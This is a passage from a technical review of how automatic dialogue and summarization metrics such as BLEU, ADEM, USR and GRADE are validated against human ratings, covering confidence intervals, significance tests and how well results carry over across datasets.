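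With so few groups, corrections for grouping are unreliable. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a usual minimum of about 50 groups. According to the paper, tests with a nominal 5% threshold produce false positives 8% to 12% of the time on panels of 11 to 20 models. DSTC6 and DSTC9 have panels of that size, and the other datasets with system-level columns have far fewer systems.

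*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), a test of language-model judges, computes its confidence intervals by resampling individual responses 5,000 times, which is valid only if the responses are independent. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, can resample whole groups instead.

### Redrawing systems, inputs or both

The bootstrap can deal with both groupings at once if researchers redraw the right units. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, worked out how to do this for automatic metrics that score summaries. They arrange the scores in a table with one row for each summarization system and one column for each input document. The metric fills one such table and the human ratings fill another. There are three ways to redraw them:

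- Redraw the inputs and keep the systems fixed. The interval then applies to these particular systems on new documents.
- Redraw the systems and keep the inputs fixed. The interval applies to new systems on these particular documents.
- Redraw both. The interval applies to new systems on new documents.

The third version draws as many rows as there are systems, with replacement, so some systems can appear more than once and others not at all. It draws columns the same way, then recomputes the correlation from the corresponding cells of both tables. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the correlations form the confidence interval.

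To see which version works best, Deutsch and colleagues randomly split the systems and inputs in each of three existing sets of rated summaries into two halves. They computed an interval from one half, checked whether it contained the correlation in the other half, and repeated this 1,000 times. The table shows how often the interval contained that correlation for one metric, QAEval, using system-level Pearson correlations. The last row uses the Fisher formula.

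| Method | 58 systems, 48 inputs | 16 systems, 100 inputs | 25 systems, 100 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redraw inputs | 58% | 70% | 68% |
| Redraw systems | 76% | 81% | 80% |
| Redraw both | 82% | 98% | 94% |
| Fisher formula | 72% | 87% | 85% |

Deutsch and colleagues take 95% coverage as the target and conclude that redrawing both systems and inputs is best. That target is probably too high, because the other half of the data supplies only an estimate of the true correlation, with its own sampling error. If the errors in the two halves are equally large and roughly normal, a correct 95% interval contains the second estimate about 83% of the time. By that standard, redrawing both gives intervals that are too wide on two of the three datasets, and the Fisher formula does about as well overall. Redrawing only the inputs gives intervals that are too narrow by either standard. The choice of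 systems therefore adds more uncertainty than the choice of documents, and collecting more documents for the same few systems can't remove it.

Deutsch and colleagues found very wide intervals when they redrew both. They measured correlation with Kendall's τ, the share of system pairs that metric and raters put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For ROUGE-2, a word-overlap metric, the system-level interval was 0.49 to 0.74 on the dataset with 58 systems and -0.09 to 0.84 on the one with 16. On the smaller dataset, ROUGE-2 could therefore be putting anywhere from about 8% to 54% of system pairs in the opposite order from the raters, although Deutsch and colleagues doubt that the true value is near either end.

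Better ratings help only partly. For their 2022 set of summary ratings, Liu and colleagues split each reference summary into short single facts and had crowdworkers check whether a system's summary contained each one. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 1 when raters agree completely, was 0.75, against 0.66 and 0.49 in two earlier collections. But the confidence intervals for the metrics' system-level correlations were still wide with 12 systems and 500 news articles.

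Liu and colleagues also sorted the 66 possible pairs of those 12 systems into six groups of 11, from the smallest quality gap to the largest. In the group with the largest gaps, all 14 metrics ordered every pair as the ratings did. In the group with the smallest gaps, ROUGE-1 got 6 of 11 pairs right and BERTScore got 5. SummaQA did best in that group, with 9, although it had the lowest correlation of the 14 across summaries of the same article. The ranking of metrics in that group is mostly noise because it rests on only 11 closely matched pairs.

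All of this evidence comes from summaries. The reasoning also applies to dialogue because the data have the same layout, with several generators responding to the same contexts and a metric and a group of raters scoring every response. The numbers may differ, but the dialogue datasets in which generators share contexts have between 2 and 20 generators, so their system-level intervals are unlikely to be much narrower.

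Some dialogue datasets, such as DSTC9, need a different version of the resampling procedure because each conversation belongs to one chatbot and there are no shared inputs. This version redraws chatbots first, then conversations within each. No version works for the GRADE sets with two generators, because half of all redraws would pick the same generator twice and a correlation needs at least two different points.

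### Comparing two metrics on the same responses

When two metrics score the same responses, their correlations with the ratings rise and fall together from sample to sample. The Williams test allows for this. It needs each metric's correlation with the ratings, r₁ and r₂, the correlation between the two metrics, r₁₂, and the number of items:

t = (r₁ − r₂) × √( (n − 1)(1 + r₁₂) / (2K(n − 1)/(n − 3) + ¼(r₁ + r₂)²(1 − r₁₂)³) )

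where K = 1 − r₁₂² − r₁² − r₂² + 2r₁₂r₁r₂. The result follows Student's t distribution with n − 3 degrees of freedom if the two metrics are equally good.

The test result depends heavily on r₁₂, the correlation between the two metrics, which papers seldom report. The next table applies the test to two comparisons from Yeh and colleagues, using different assumed values of r₁₂. The first compares USR (0.412) with BERT-RUBER (0.342) at the turn level, on the 300 responses of USR-TopicalChat. The second compares BERT-RUBER (0.825) with BERTScore (0.671) at the system level, on the 20 generators of DSTC6.

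| Correlation between the two metrics | p-value, USR and BERT-RUBER | p-value, BERT-RUBER and BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.003 | 0.02 |

When two metrics give nearly the same scores, sampling noise affects both in the same way. A small gap between their correlations with human ratings can therefore be significant even when a larger gap between two other metrics is not, as *A Semantically Motivated Approach to Compute ROUGE Scores* (2017) points out. Yeh and colleagues conclude that BERTScore performs poorly at the system level on DSTC6 despite having the highest turn-level correlation there. The second column of p-values suggests that the data support this conclusion only if BERTScore's scores are very closely related to those of the better metrics. Responses that share a context also make the turn-level p-values too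 small.

Unlike the Williams test, a permutation test does not assume normally distributed scores. If two metrics are equally good, it shouldn't matter which one produced which score. The test therefore puts both metrics on the same scale, then repeatedly swaps their scores for each summary with probability one half and recomputes the difference between the two correlations. The p-value is the share of recomputed differences that are larger than the original one.

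Deutsch and colleagues compared the power of these tests by computing ROUGE-1 from a random fraction of each summary's words. They assumed that this version was worse than full ROUGE-1 and counted how often each test found the full version better. The permutation test did best at every fraction. The bootstrap had almost no power at the system level, and the Williams test almost never found a difference. Low correlations explain the Williams test's failure. In the machine translation data that Deutsch and colleagues checked, where metrics' system-level correlations averaged about 0.9, the test found 81 of 231 differences between metrics significant. When they shifted the same correlations down to an average of 0.6, only 3 remained significant. Turn-level correlations for dialogue are mostly below 0.6.

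The simulation measured how often each test detects a real difference, but not how often it reports one that doesn't exist. Swapping scores summary by summary gives the two shuffled metrics nearly the same average for each system, so the differences between them may be too small, and the test may report system-level differences too easily. It's safer to read the test's positive results as applying to the systems in the dataset than to new ones.

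Even with the more powerful permutation test, few differences between metrics were significant. Deutsch and colleagues compared ten families of metrics and corrected for the number of tests. On two of the three datasets, QAEval and BERTScore were better than several others at the system level but did not differ significantly from each other. No other metric consistently beat all versions of ROUGE, which dates from 2004. On the third dataset, the ROUGE variants did well, and S3, a metric partly built from ROUGE scores, beat most others. Liu and colleagues applied the permutation test to 190 pairs of metrics, using samples of different sizes. Significant differences were rare when two metrics performed similarly, and more common when the sample had more articles.

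### Non-significant differences

Failing to find a difference between two metrics doesn't show that they are equally good. The annual metrics task at WMT, a machine translation conference, gives first place to every metric that no other metric significantly beats. According to *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* (2019), nine metrics shared first place for Chinese-to-English in 2017. Any of the nine could be the best, and some may be clearly worse than others.

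A tie between metrics is more informative when the sample is large. *To Ship or Not to Ship* (Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues, 2021) also treats metrics as comparable if they fall within the confidence interval of the best one, but it uses 3,344 pairs of translation systems. It measures the share of pairs that a metric orders as raters do, and COMET scored highest, at 83.4%. If the pairs were independent, COMET's interval would be about ±1.3 percentage points, so a tie with it would rule out a large gap. *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics* (2024) proposes a softer version of this measure that is more stable with few systems and distinguishes more metrics.

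Samples in dialogue studies are often far smaller. *Rethinking Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Personalized Dialogue* (2026) used Williams tests on 40 dialogues with two human raters. OpenAI's o1, acting as a judge, correlated 0.487 with the first rater, significantly higher than BLEU's 0.081 (p = 0.041). Another language-model judge correlated 0.309 with the second rater, which was not significantly higher than BLEU's 0.015 (p = 0.179). The gap of 0.29 has a rough 95% interval of -0.14 to 0.73, so the second judge may be no better than BLEU or much better.

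In the same table, the second rater's scores correlated 0.555 with the first rater's and 0.552 with o1's, and the test of the difference gives p = 0.974. The Williams formula, applied to the three correlations in the table, gives a standard error of about 0.13 for the difference, so the 95% interval runs from about -0.26 to 0.27. The high p-value therefore does not show that o1 agrees with a person as well as another person does, because o1 could be considerably worse than a human rater or considerably better.

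Overlapping confidence intervals lead to the same mistake. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) tests a model that listens to conversations with voice assistants and rates them on eight qualities. The paper correctly resamples whole sessions, then compares the interval for agreement between the model and people with the interval for agreement among people. The two overlap for seven of the eight qualities, which the paper treats as parity. One of the seven is accent handling, where the interval is -0.01 to 0.29 among people and -0.12 to 0.17 for the model. The human raters barely agreed with each other on that quality, so matching them is no evidence that the model is reliable. Intervals can also overlap when a direct test of the difference would be significant, particularly when both correlations share the same ratings.

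A researcher can test whether two metrics are about equally good by applying the equivalence test for a single correlation to the difference between their correlations with the ratings. Suppose the margin is 0.1 and the metrics each correlate 0.35 with the ratings and 0.5 with each other. The test then needs about 230 independent responses even if the two observed correlations are identical, and more if responses share contexts. Few system-level studies have enough generators for this test. With 20 generators and all three correlations at 0.8, the interval extends about 0.15 on either side of the observed difference, so even DSTC6 has too few to show equivalence within 0.1.

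## Studies that test metrics on one rated sample

Much of what researchers believe about dialogue metrics comes from papers that collected one set of human ratings and computed every correlation on it. Such a study can show whether a metric works with those generators, conversations and raters, but not which of them the result depends on, because none of them varies while the others stay fixed. The best-known examples are a 2016 survey that discredited word-overlap metrics for dialogue and the papers that introduced two trained metrics, ADEM and USR. Other teams have since re-examined all of these results.

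### Word overlap on Twitter and Ubuntu

In 2016 many researchers compared chatbots by BLEU scores. For *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, Liu and colleagues took 20 contexts from Twitter conversations and 20 from the Ubuntu Dialogue Corpus, a collection of technical support chats. Each context had five candidate replies:

- an utterance drawn at random from elsewhere in the test set
- a stored reply that a word-matching method (TF-IDF) selected
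- a stored reply that a neural network (the Dual Encoder) selected
- a reply composed by HRED, a recurrent network
- a new reply from a person

Twenty-five volunteers from a computer science department rated the appropriateness of all 100 replies per dataset on a scale from 1 to 5. Liu and colleagues excluded two volunteers who agreed poorly with the others, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance) below 0.2.

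Rater noise can't explain weak correlations, because each reply had 23 ratings. When Liu and colleagues split the raters into two random halves, the Spearman correlation between the halves was 0.95 on Twitter and 0.96 on Ubuntu. The random replies also widened the range of quality, which made it easier for the metrics to correlate with ratings. But people had written 80 of the 100 replies in each dataset, because HRED was the only system that composed its own text.

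The table gives the Pearson correlations for seven of the nine metrics. Greedy matching pairs each word with the word in the other text whose vector is closest. Vector extrema represents a sentence by the most extreme value in each position across its word vectors. The p-values in brackets come from Liu and colleagues. The 95% intervals and the last column are calculated with the Fisher formulas, using 100 replies per dataset.

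| Metric | Twitter | Interval | Ubuntu | Interval | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy matching | 0.199 (0.047) | 0.00 to 0.38 | 0.020 (0.84) | -0.18 to 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Embedding average | 0.197 (0.049) | 0.00 to 0.38 | -0.163 (0.10) | -0.35 to 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Vector extrema | 0.184 (0.067) | -0.01 to 0.37 | -0.003 (0.98) | -0.20 to 0.19 | 0.19 |
| METEOR | 0.193 (0.055) | 0.00 to 0.37 | 0.142 (0.16) | -0.06 to 0.33 | 0.72 |
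| BLEU-2 | 0.387 (<0.01) | 0.21 to 0.54 | 0.059 (0.56) | -0.14 to 0.25 | 0.01 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.139 (0.17) | -0.06 to 0.33 | 0.113 (0.26) | -0.09 to 0.30 | 0.85 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.097 (0.34) | -0.10 to 0.29 | 0.064 (0.53) | -0.13 to 0.26 | 0.82 |

Liu and colleagues concluded that the metrics correlate very weakly with human ratings on Twitter and not at all on Ubuntu, which implies that the metrics behave differently on the two datasets. Greedy matching has a significant correlation on Twitter and not on Ubuntu, but the difference between the two correlations has a p-value of 0.21. Its Twitter correlation would not be significant with 97 replies instead of 100, and 100 replies to 20 contexts probably carry less information than 100 independent ones. The correlations for the embedding average and BLEU-2 do differ between the datasets at p = 0.01, but a Bonferroni correction for nine metrics requires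 0.0056.

A sample of 100 replies is also too small to support the claim of no correlation on Ubuntu. The intervals for Ubuntu reach as high as 0.33, and a 90% interval for a correlation near zero extends about 0.17 on either side, so no result from this sample could have shown that a correlation lies between -0.1 and 0.1. Liu and colleagues suggest that correct Ubuntu replies contain technical words that the models seldom produce. This may explain a gap in correlation between the datasets, but for most of the metrics the sample doesn't establish that there is one.

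BLEU-2 on Twitter looked like the exception. Liu and colleagues computed 36 correlations, counting both coefficients, and only four pass a Bonferroni correction, all for versions of BLEU on Twitter. Two of these are the Spearman values for BLEU-3 and BLEU-4, which add little to the BLEU-2 result. Only four replies had a BLEU-4 score above 10⁻⁹, and the smoothing constant meant the rest were ranked by their shorter matches, so these scores were effectively a noisy copy of BLEU-2.

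Liu and colleagues found that BLEU-2's Pearson correlation with human ratings fell from 0.39 to 0.13 when they removed punctuation and stopwords (very common words such as "the"). By the Williams test, this fall is significant if the two versions of BLEU-2 correlate at 0.2 or more with each other, which is likely. They concluded that BLEU is sensitive to features that don't affect meaning, although the same change raised BLEU-1's correlation from 0.13 to 0.21.

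A year later, Lowe, Noseworthy and colleagues (2017), in *Towards an Automatic Turing Test*, found a probable cause. Every utterance in the rated data began with a speaker marker left over from preparing the text for HRED, so any two replies that began with the same marker followed by the same word shared a two-word sequence. Without the markers, BLEU-2 had a Pearson correlation of 0.08 (p = 0.43), ROUGE had -0.01, and no overlap metric correlated significantly with the human ratings. The strongest correlation in the 2016 survey was thus largely an artefact of file preparation, which the correction for multiple tests did not catch because such corrections guard only against chance.

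On the full Ubuntu test set, the embedding average metric scored HRED at 0.580 and a simpler LSTM model at 0.130, with 95% intervals of ±0.003. Liu and colleagues warn that such a clear separation can tempt researchers to trust a metric that doesn't track human judgement. The warning is sound, but this example doesn't prove it, because human raters might have seen the same gap. Volunteers in the survey rated no LSTM replies, and Liu and colleagues computed no system-level correlations.

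Later studies support the finding that word overlap is a weak guide to quality in open conversation. On 4,104 newly rated Twitter replies, Lowe and colleagues got Pearson correlations of 0.08 for BLEU-2 (interval 0.05 to 0.11), 0.11 for ROUGE and 0.02 for METEOR. Each reply had only one rating, so rater noise lowers these values somewhat. In *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems* (2022), no word-overlap metric had a strong positive correlation with ratings from a new protocol. That protocol gave nearly the same system scores in two separate runs (r = 0.969).

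Metrics correlate better with human ratings when they have more reference replies to compare against, but the correlations are still weak. *Investigating Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems With Human Generated Multiple References* (Gupta, Mehri and colleagues, 2019) used a design much like that of 2016, with 100 contexts from DailyDialog, five replies to each and five crowdworkers per reply. BLEU-2's Pearson correlation was 0.18 with one reference and 0.29 (interval 0.21 to 0.37) with five, and the correlations of all eleven metrics rose. The gain mostly levelled off after three to five references.

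Gupta and colleagues also scored four models and a human on the whole test set of 6,740 contexts. BLEU-2 ranked the human replies below those of three models when it used one reference, but well above those of all four when it used several. Gupta and colleagues conclude that metrics with multiple references consistently rank human replies highest, but their figures contain two exceptions. Vector extrema, which had the highest Pearson correlation with single ratings, gave a sequence-to-sequence model 0.619 and the human replies 0.613. Greedy matching also scored that model slightly higher than the human replies.

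The 2016 result doesn't hold for every kind of dialogue. Liu and colleagues expected BLEU to do better when a system only has to put a fixed message into words, because the range of good answers is much narrower. Sharma, El Asri and colleagues tested this in *Relevance of Unsupervised Metrics in Task-Oriented Dialogue for Evaluating Natural Language Generation* (2017) and found stronger correlations in task-oriented dialogue than others had reported for open conversation.

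### ADEM and the limits of one dataset

If fixed formulas fail, a metric can learn from human ratings instead. Lowe and colleagues built ADEM (Automatic Dialogue Evaluation Model) this way. They collected 4,104 replies to 1,026 Twitter contexts, with replies coming from TF-IDF, the Dual Encoder, HRED and people, and had crowdworkers rate them from 1 to 5. They trained ADEM on 2,872 of the replies, tuned it on 616 and tested it on the other 616, with no context in more than one part.

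A recurrent network turns the context, the reference and the response into vectors c, r and r̂. The score is

(cᵀM r̂ + rᵀN r̂ − α) / β

where M and N are matrices that training adjusts, and α and β are constants that place the initial scores between 1 and 5. The score is high when the response vector lines up with the transformed vectors of the context and the reference. Training minimises the squared difference between scores and ratings. The recurrent network itself had learned to predict the next tweet and did not change during this stage. Before M and N had learned from the ratings, the Pearson correlation on the test set was -0.01.

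After training, ADEM's correlation with the ratings was 0.436, with an interval of 0.37 to 0.50, compared with 0.12 for BLEU-2 and 0.15 for ROUGE. Versions of ADEM that used only the context or only the reference each reached 0.36. This is good evidence that ADEM predicts ratings on new contexts from the same collection. However, reply length alone had a correlation of 0.27 with the ratings, with shorter replies scoring higher. Lowe and colleagues resampled their training data so that ADEM couldn't rely on length.

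Lowe and colleagues report a system-level correlation of 0.954 for their metric and call it significant (p = 0.046). The correlation rests on only four points, one for each source of replies, and its Fisher interval runs from -0.09 to 1.00, though the approximation is rough with so few points. They also call the overlap metrics "completely deficient" because they don't reproduce the order of the four sources. BLEU-2's system-level correlation was 0.308, with an interval from -0.93 to 0.98, so four sources can't show that it fails either.

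Any useful metric has to score systems that did not exist when it was trained. To test whether ADEM could do this, Lowe and colleagues retrained it four times, each time leaving out all the replies from one source.

| Source left out of training | Pearson on the whole test set | Pearson on replies from that source | p-value for that source |
|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | 0.409 | 0.196 | 0.015 |
| Dual Encoder | 0.373 | 0.027 | 0.74 |
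| HRED | 0.396 | 0.148 | 0.07 |
| Human | 0.298 | 0.148 | 0.07 |
| A random 25% of replies | 0.384 | not reported | not reported |

Lowe and colleagues conclude that ADEM generalizes to every source except the Dual Encoder, but each source supplies only about 154 test replies. The difference between the correlations for HRED (0.148) and the Dual Encoder (0.027) has a p-value of 0.29, which is not enough evidence that ADEM generalizes to one and not the other.

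The drop from about 0.4 to an average of 0.13 is hard to interpret for another reason. Replies from one source differ less in quality than replies from all four, and this narrower range would lower the correlation even if ADEM had trained on that source. The paper doesn't report the correlation within each source for the ADEM trained on all four, which would separate the two effects. The experiment therefore shows that ADEM's scores correlate weakly with human ratings within a single unseen source, but not how much of that is due to the source being new.

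All four sources also share the same contexts and the same pool of crowdworkers. Lowe and colleagues tested ADEM outside that collection, on the 2016 ratings, but did not publish the result at the time. One of ADEM's creators later wrote on the site ML Retrospectives that the metric "didn't correlate with human judgements at all", either on Ubuntu, where the team expected this, or on Twitter, where they did not expect it. The account gives no figures, but 100 replies are enough to rule out a true correlation of 0.44 when the observed value is close to zero.

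The 2016 Twitter ratings covered the same kind of conversation and the same four kinds of reply, plus random ones. The raters were computer science students instead of crowdworkers, and the team attributed the failure to this and other differences in data collection. If the raters caused the failure, ADEM had learned the rating habits of one group.

The same account describes a small check in which a student used ADEM to score 84 handmade replies in seven groups. Short irrelevant replies averaged 3.5, as high as short relevant ones, while long irrelevant replies averaged 2.7. ADEM's creator blames the size of the dataset and the crowdworkers' replies, which were as short as the rules allowed because the pay was low and nothing rewarded longer ones. Resampling for length probably did not remove that bias. The creator also admits to choosing the paper's example scores by hand, and knew of nobody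 who had used ADEM to evaluate a dialogue system.

In *Re-evaluating ADEM*, Sai, Das Gupta and colleagues (2019) tested the trained model on altered replies. They started from Twitter replies that crowdworkers had rated 4 or higher on average. ADEM gave these a mean score of 2.75 (standard deviation 0.34).

| Reply given to ADEM | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Original reply | 2.75 |
| Same words in reverse order | 2.75 |
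| Same words in random order | 2.73 |
| The context repeated as the reply | 3.03 |
| "fantastic! how are you?" for every context | 3.18 |

The last of these outscored the original reply in 87% of cases. The narrow range of scores, which Sai and colleagues treat as a central flaw, wouldn't by itself lower a correlation. If every score moved halfway towards the mean, Pearson and Spearman would stay the same. The original replies were also all good, so a sound metric would give them similar scores too, though higher ones. The more serious problem is that nonsense and good replies get the same scores.

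Sai and colleagues trace part of this to ADEM's formula, in which the score is a linear function of the response vector for a given context and reference. A bad reply whose vector lies between those of two good replies must therefore get a score between theirs. The researchers also searched a database of 470,000 tweets for the reply that ADEM scored highest in each context. ADEM gave these replies an average score of 3.93, but human raters gave a sample of 250 top-scoring replies an average of 1.9.

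Results on other rated datasets agree with these tests. Yeh and colleagues got turn-level Pearson correlations for ADEM between -0.14 and 0.06 on the USR and GRADE datasets. On DSTC6, which also comes from Twitter, ADEM's correlation was 0.15, about the same as BLEU's 0.13. Learning from ratings had given ADEM a clear advantage over BLEU on its own test set, but that advantage didn't carry over to new data.

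Metrics that train without ratings can fail in a similar way. Sai, Mohankumar and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Dialog Evaluation with a Multi-reference Adversarial Dataset and Large Scale Pretraining*, had people write irrelevant replies designed to look relevant. Trained metrics that could reject random replies did substantially worse on these replies. Pretraining a new metric, DEB, on 727 million Reddit conversations raised its accuracy on random replies to 88%, but it also did substantially worse on the deceptive ones.

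### USR and the perfect system-level score

Mehri and Eskenazi validated USR on their own ratings of Topical-Chat and PersonaChat responses. They report turn-level Spearman correlations of 0.42 on Topical-Chat and 0.48 on PersonaChat, and a system-level correlation of 1.0 on both.

USR's Pearson and Spearman correlations on Topical-Chat were both 0.42, with an interval of about 0.32 to 0.51 if the responses are treated as independent. Two human raters' scores for overall quality correlated at 0.72 on average. On the same responses, METEOR had a Pearson correlation of 0.34 and a Spearman correlation of 0.39. By the Williams test, USR's lead in Pearson correlation is significant only if the two metrics correlate with each other at about 0.7 or more. On PersonaChat, METEOR's Pearson correlation was 0.25, and USR's lead is significant whatever the correlation between the two metrics.

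The 0.48 on PersonaChat is the correlation for one USR sub-score, the model that tells the true next turn from a random one, not for the combined metric. The USR paper's main tables and appendix give the same turn-level figures with the headings "Pearson" and "Spearman" swapped. Yeh and colleagues' values for BLEU and METEOR match the appendix. If the appendix's headings are right, the combined metric has a Pearson correlation of 0.47 and a Spearman correlation of 0.41, while the sub-score has higher correlations of 0.48 and 0.61.

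Both sets of figures are probably somewhat too high, because Mehri and Eskenazi chose the parts of USR using the same responses they tested it on and held none back for a final test. For each quality, such as naturalness or use of knowledge, the regression used the sub-score that correlated best with the ratings of that quality, and the best sub-scores differed between the two datasets. The bias is probably small because there were only a few sub-scores to choose from, but the paper doesn't measure it.

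USR's system-level correlation of 1.0 is much weaker evidence than it looks, because it was computed over only five sources of replies on Topical-Chat and four on PersonaChat. With four sources, even a perfect ranking isn't statistically significant. On Topical-Chat, nine other metrics and sub-scores, including METEOR and three versions of BLEU, had a Spearman correlation of 0.9, which means their rankings differed from the human ranking only by swapping two adjacent sources.

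The raters' ranking of the systems was too uncertain for a perfect match with it to mean much. Two of the four Transformer variants had average ratings of 2.40 and 2.39. Each average came from 180 ratings, three for each of 60 responses, so the gap amounts to about two rating points, and a single more generous rating could have reversed the order. When Yeh and colleagues ran USR on the same responses, its system-level Spearman correlation was 0.9.

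On PersonaChat, the word-overlap measure F-1 also ranked the four sources perfectly. Its Pearson correlation was 0.996 at the system level, higher than USR's 0.81, but only 0.14 at the turn level. Mehri and Eskenazi nevertheless write that USR significantly outperforms all other metrics at the system level (p < 0.01). Someone choosing a metric by the PersonaChat system-level correlations alone would pick F-1, even though a meaningless string can score well on it.

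Mehri and Eskenazi recommend using USR alongside human evaluation to tune a system during development, but advise against using it to claim that one system is better than another. They also warn that it may not work for systems that select stored replies. The same team produced both datasets, with the same six researchers as raters and the same instructions, so agreement between them is only a modest test of whether USR works elsewhere. On the three GRADE datasets, which used other generators and had crowdworkers as raters, Yeh and colleagues found turn-level Pearson correlations for USR of 0.50, 0.26 and 0.06.

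## Studies that run the same metrics on many datasets

Running the same metrics on several rated datasets shows how well each metric's correlation with human ratings carries over from one dataset to another. Two papers have done this for dialogue, and a series of competitions has added a safeguard by keeping the test ratings secret until the end.

### Twenty-three metrics on ten datasets

Yeh and colleagues compared 23 metrics on ten datasets. They left out 14 other metrics, five of them because the creators had released no code or no trained model. They used public trained models unchanged, and trained RUBER, BERT-RUBER and PONE themselves on DailyDialog. Metrics that need a reference reply could run on only six datasets, while reference-free metrics could run on nearly all. Two of the three researchers had built USR and FED and their rated datasets, so the comparison is not fully independent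 of the metrics in it.

The next table gives turn-level Pearson correlations for five metrics. Pang and colleagues developed HolisticEval and collected the dataset in the last column to test it. DEB is a metric pretrained on Reddit conversations.

| Metric | GRADE-ConvAI2 | USR-TopicalChat | DSTC6 | GRADE-DailyDialog | Pang and colleagues' DailyDialog set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRADE | 0.566 | 0.200 | 0.119 | 0.278 | 0.678 |
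| USR | 0.501 | 0.412 | 0.184 | 0.057 | 0.589 |
| DEB | 0.426 | 0.180 | 0.211 | 0.337 | 0.584 |
| HolisticEval | -0.030 | -0.147 | 0.001 | 0.025 | 0.670 |
| BERTScore | 0.225 | 0.298 | 0.369 | 0.129 | needs a reference |

Sampling noise explains little of this spread. A test of the difference between GRADE's correlations of 0.566 and 0.200, treated as independent, gives z = 6.2, above the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5% level. Even if shared contexts reduced both effective sample sizes to a quarter, z would be 3.1.

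Across all nine datasets that have turn-level ratings, the Fisher-transformed correlations have a standard deviation of 0.26 for GRADE and 0.23 for USR. Sampling error alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.05 with samples of these sizes, so real differences between the datasets account for more than nine-tenths of the variance for both metrics.

A metric's published correlation on one dataset may not hold for new conversations. The 95% confidence interval for GRADE on GRADE-ConvAI2 runs from 0.51 to 0.62, but it covers only new responses of the same kind. If the nine datasets were a random sample of those a user might meet, the 95% range for GRADE's correlation on a tenth dataset would be roughly -0.2 to 0.8. They aren't a random sample, since three use DailyDialog and three come from one team, so this range is only a rough guide, but it reflects the uncertainty about a new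 dataset much better than the narrow interval does.

The ranking of the metrics also changes between datasets. On DSTC6, BERTScore has the highest correlation of all the metrics compared and GRADE has one of the lower ones, but on GRADE-ConvAI2, GRADE is far ahead. Yeh and colleagues attribute this mostly to the generators, which are simple models in DSTC6 and stronger ones in the GRADE sets. Even the stronger models are now old, and Mendonça and colleagues argue that benchmarks built from such weak chatbots no longer test for the faults of current ones.

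Averaging metrics can match or beat the best single metric. Yeh and colleagues took the plain average of all their metrics' scores for each response, including the weak ones. Its Pearson correlation was 0.459 on USR-TopicalChat and 0.522 on USR-PersonaChat, higher than that of any single metric on either dataset. It equalled GRADE's 0.566 on GRADE-ConvAI2 and narrowly beat every single metric on GRADE-EmpatheticDialogues. It lost to DEB on GRADE-DailyDialog (0.163 against 0.337) and to BERTScore on DSTC6 (0.288 against 0.369). Averaging partly cancels the errors of metrics that make different mistakes, and it reduces the effect of a single metric that fails on a dataset.

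### Home advantage

Most metrics do best on the ratings that their own creators collected. HolisticEval is the plainest case, with 0.670 on its own dataset and nothing above 0.37 on the other eight. Yeh and colleagues suggest three reasons:

- Creators usually fine-tune a metric on the same collection of conversations that the rated responses come from.
- Something they noticed in their data may have shaped the design, as topic changes in the GRADE conversations may have suggested GRADE's keyword graph.
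- They may have chosen the settings by how well the metric did on those ratings.

A likely fourth reason is selection, because a team whose metric did badly on its own ratings would probably not publish it.

Some datasets are easy for every metric, so ranks are better than raw correlations for testing whether a metric does better on datasets its own team built. Eleven reference-free metrics have turn-level correlations on all nine datasets, and five of them come from teams that also built at least one of the datasets. The table gives each one's average rank among the eleven, calculated from Yeh and colleagues' Pearson values, with 1 as the best.

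| Metric | Datasets its creators built | Average rank there | Average rank on the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| USR | 2 | 1.5 | 4.4 |
| GRADE | 3 | 1.7 | 3.8 |
| HolisticEval | 1 | 2 | 8.1 |
| PredictiveEngage | 1 | 6 | 8.9 |
| FED | 1 | 6 | 9.1 |

All five metrics rank higher on their own datasets than on others. If using a metric's own dataset made no difference, that would happen by chance about one time in 32. The size of the advantage varies a lot, and other metrics can still do better. Five other metrics beat PredictiveEngage on its own dataset, and on the FED ratings, FED's correlation was 0.120 while DynaEval, which represents the dialogue as a graph, reached 0.319.

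USL-H has the best average rank over all nine datasets, 2.6. It combines a check that the response is a valid sentence, a next-sentence classifier and a language model. Its creators built none of the datasets, so its rank is better evidence of general usefulness than GRADE's (3.1) or USR's (3.8).

Training a metric on the same kind of conversations it is tested on seems to help, even when its creators did not make the test dataset. MAUDE is a classifier trained on PersonaChat to tell true replies from random ones, and its creators made none of the nine datasets. Its two highest correlations, 0.345 and 0.351, are on USR-PersonaChat and GRADE-ConvAI2, which both use persona chats. On the other seven, its correlations range from -0.036 to 0.275.

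But training on the conversations used in a rated dataset is neither necessary nor sufficient for a high correlation. The version of USR in this comparison was trained on Topical-Chat, yet its correlation was higher on GRADE-ConvAI2 than on USR-TopicalChat. GRADE was trained on DailyDialog, and three of the rated datasets use DailyDialog conversations. Its correlation was 0.278 on GRADE-DailyDialog, which GRADE's creators built, but 0.678 on the dataset from Pang and colleagues and 0.600 on the one from the PredictiveEngage team. USR's correlations on the same three datasets were 0.057, 0.589 and 0.582. All eleven reference-free metrics did worse on GRADE-DailyDialog than on the PredictiveEngage set. The three datasets use different generators, the contexts are two utterances long in one and a single utterance in the others, and the PredictiveEngage set also includes replies that people wrote.

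### Longer contexts

Yeh and colleagues also grouped the responses by context length and computed the correlations for each group. Most reference-free metrics did worse as contexts grew, but the correlations of HolisticEval, DialogRPT and FED rose, and those of USL-H, DEB and PredictiveEngage hardly changed. They suggest that the underlying language models explain the difference. The three that improved use GPT-2-type models, while most of the others use BERT, which accepts a limited length of text and learned mainly from the relations between neighbouring sentences.

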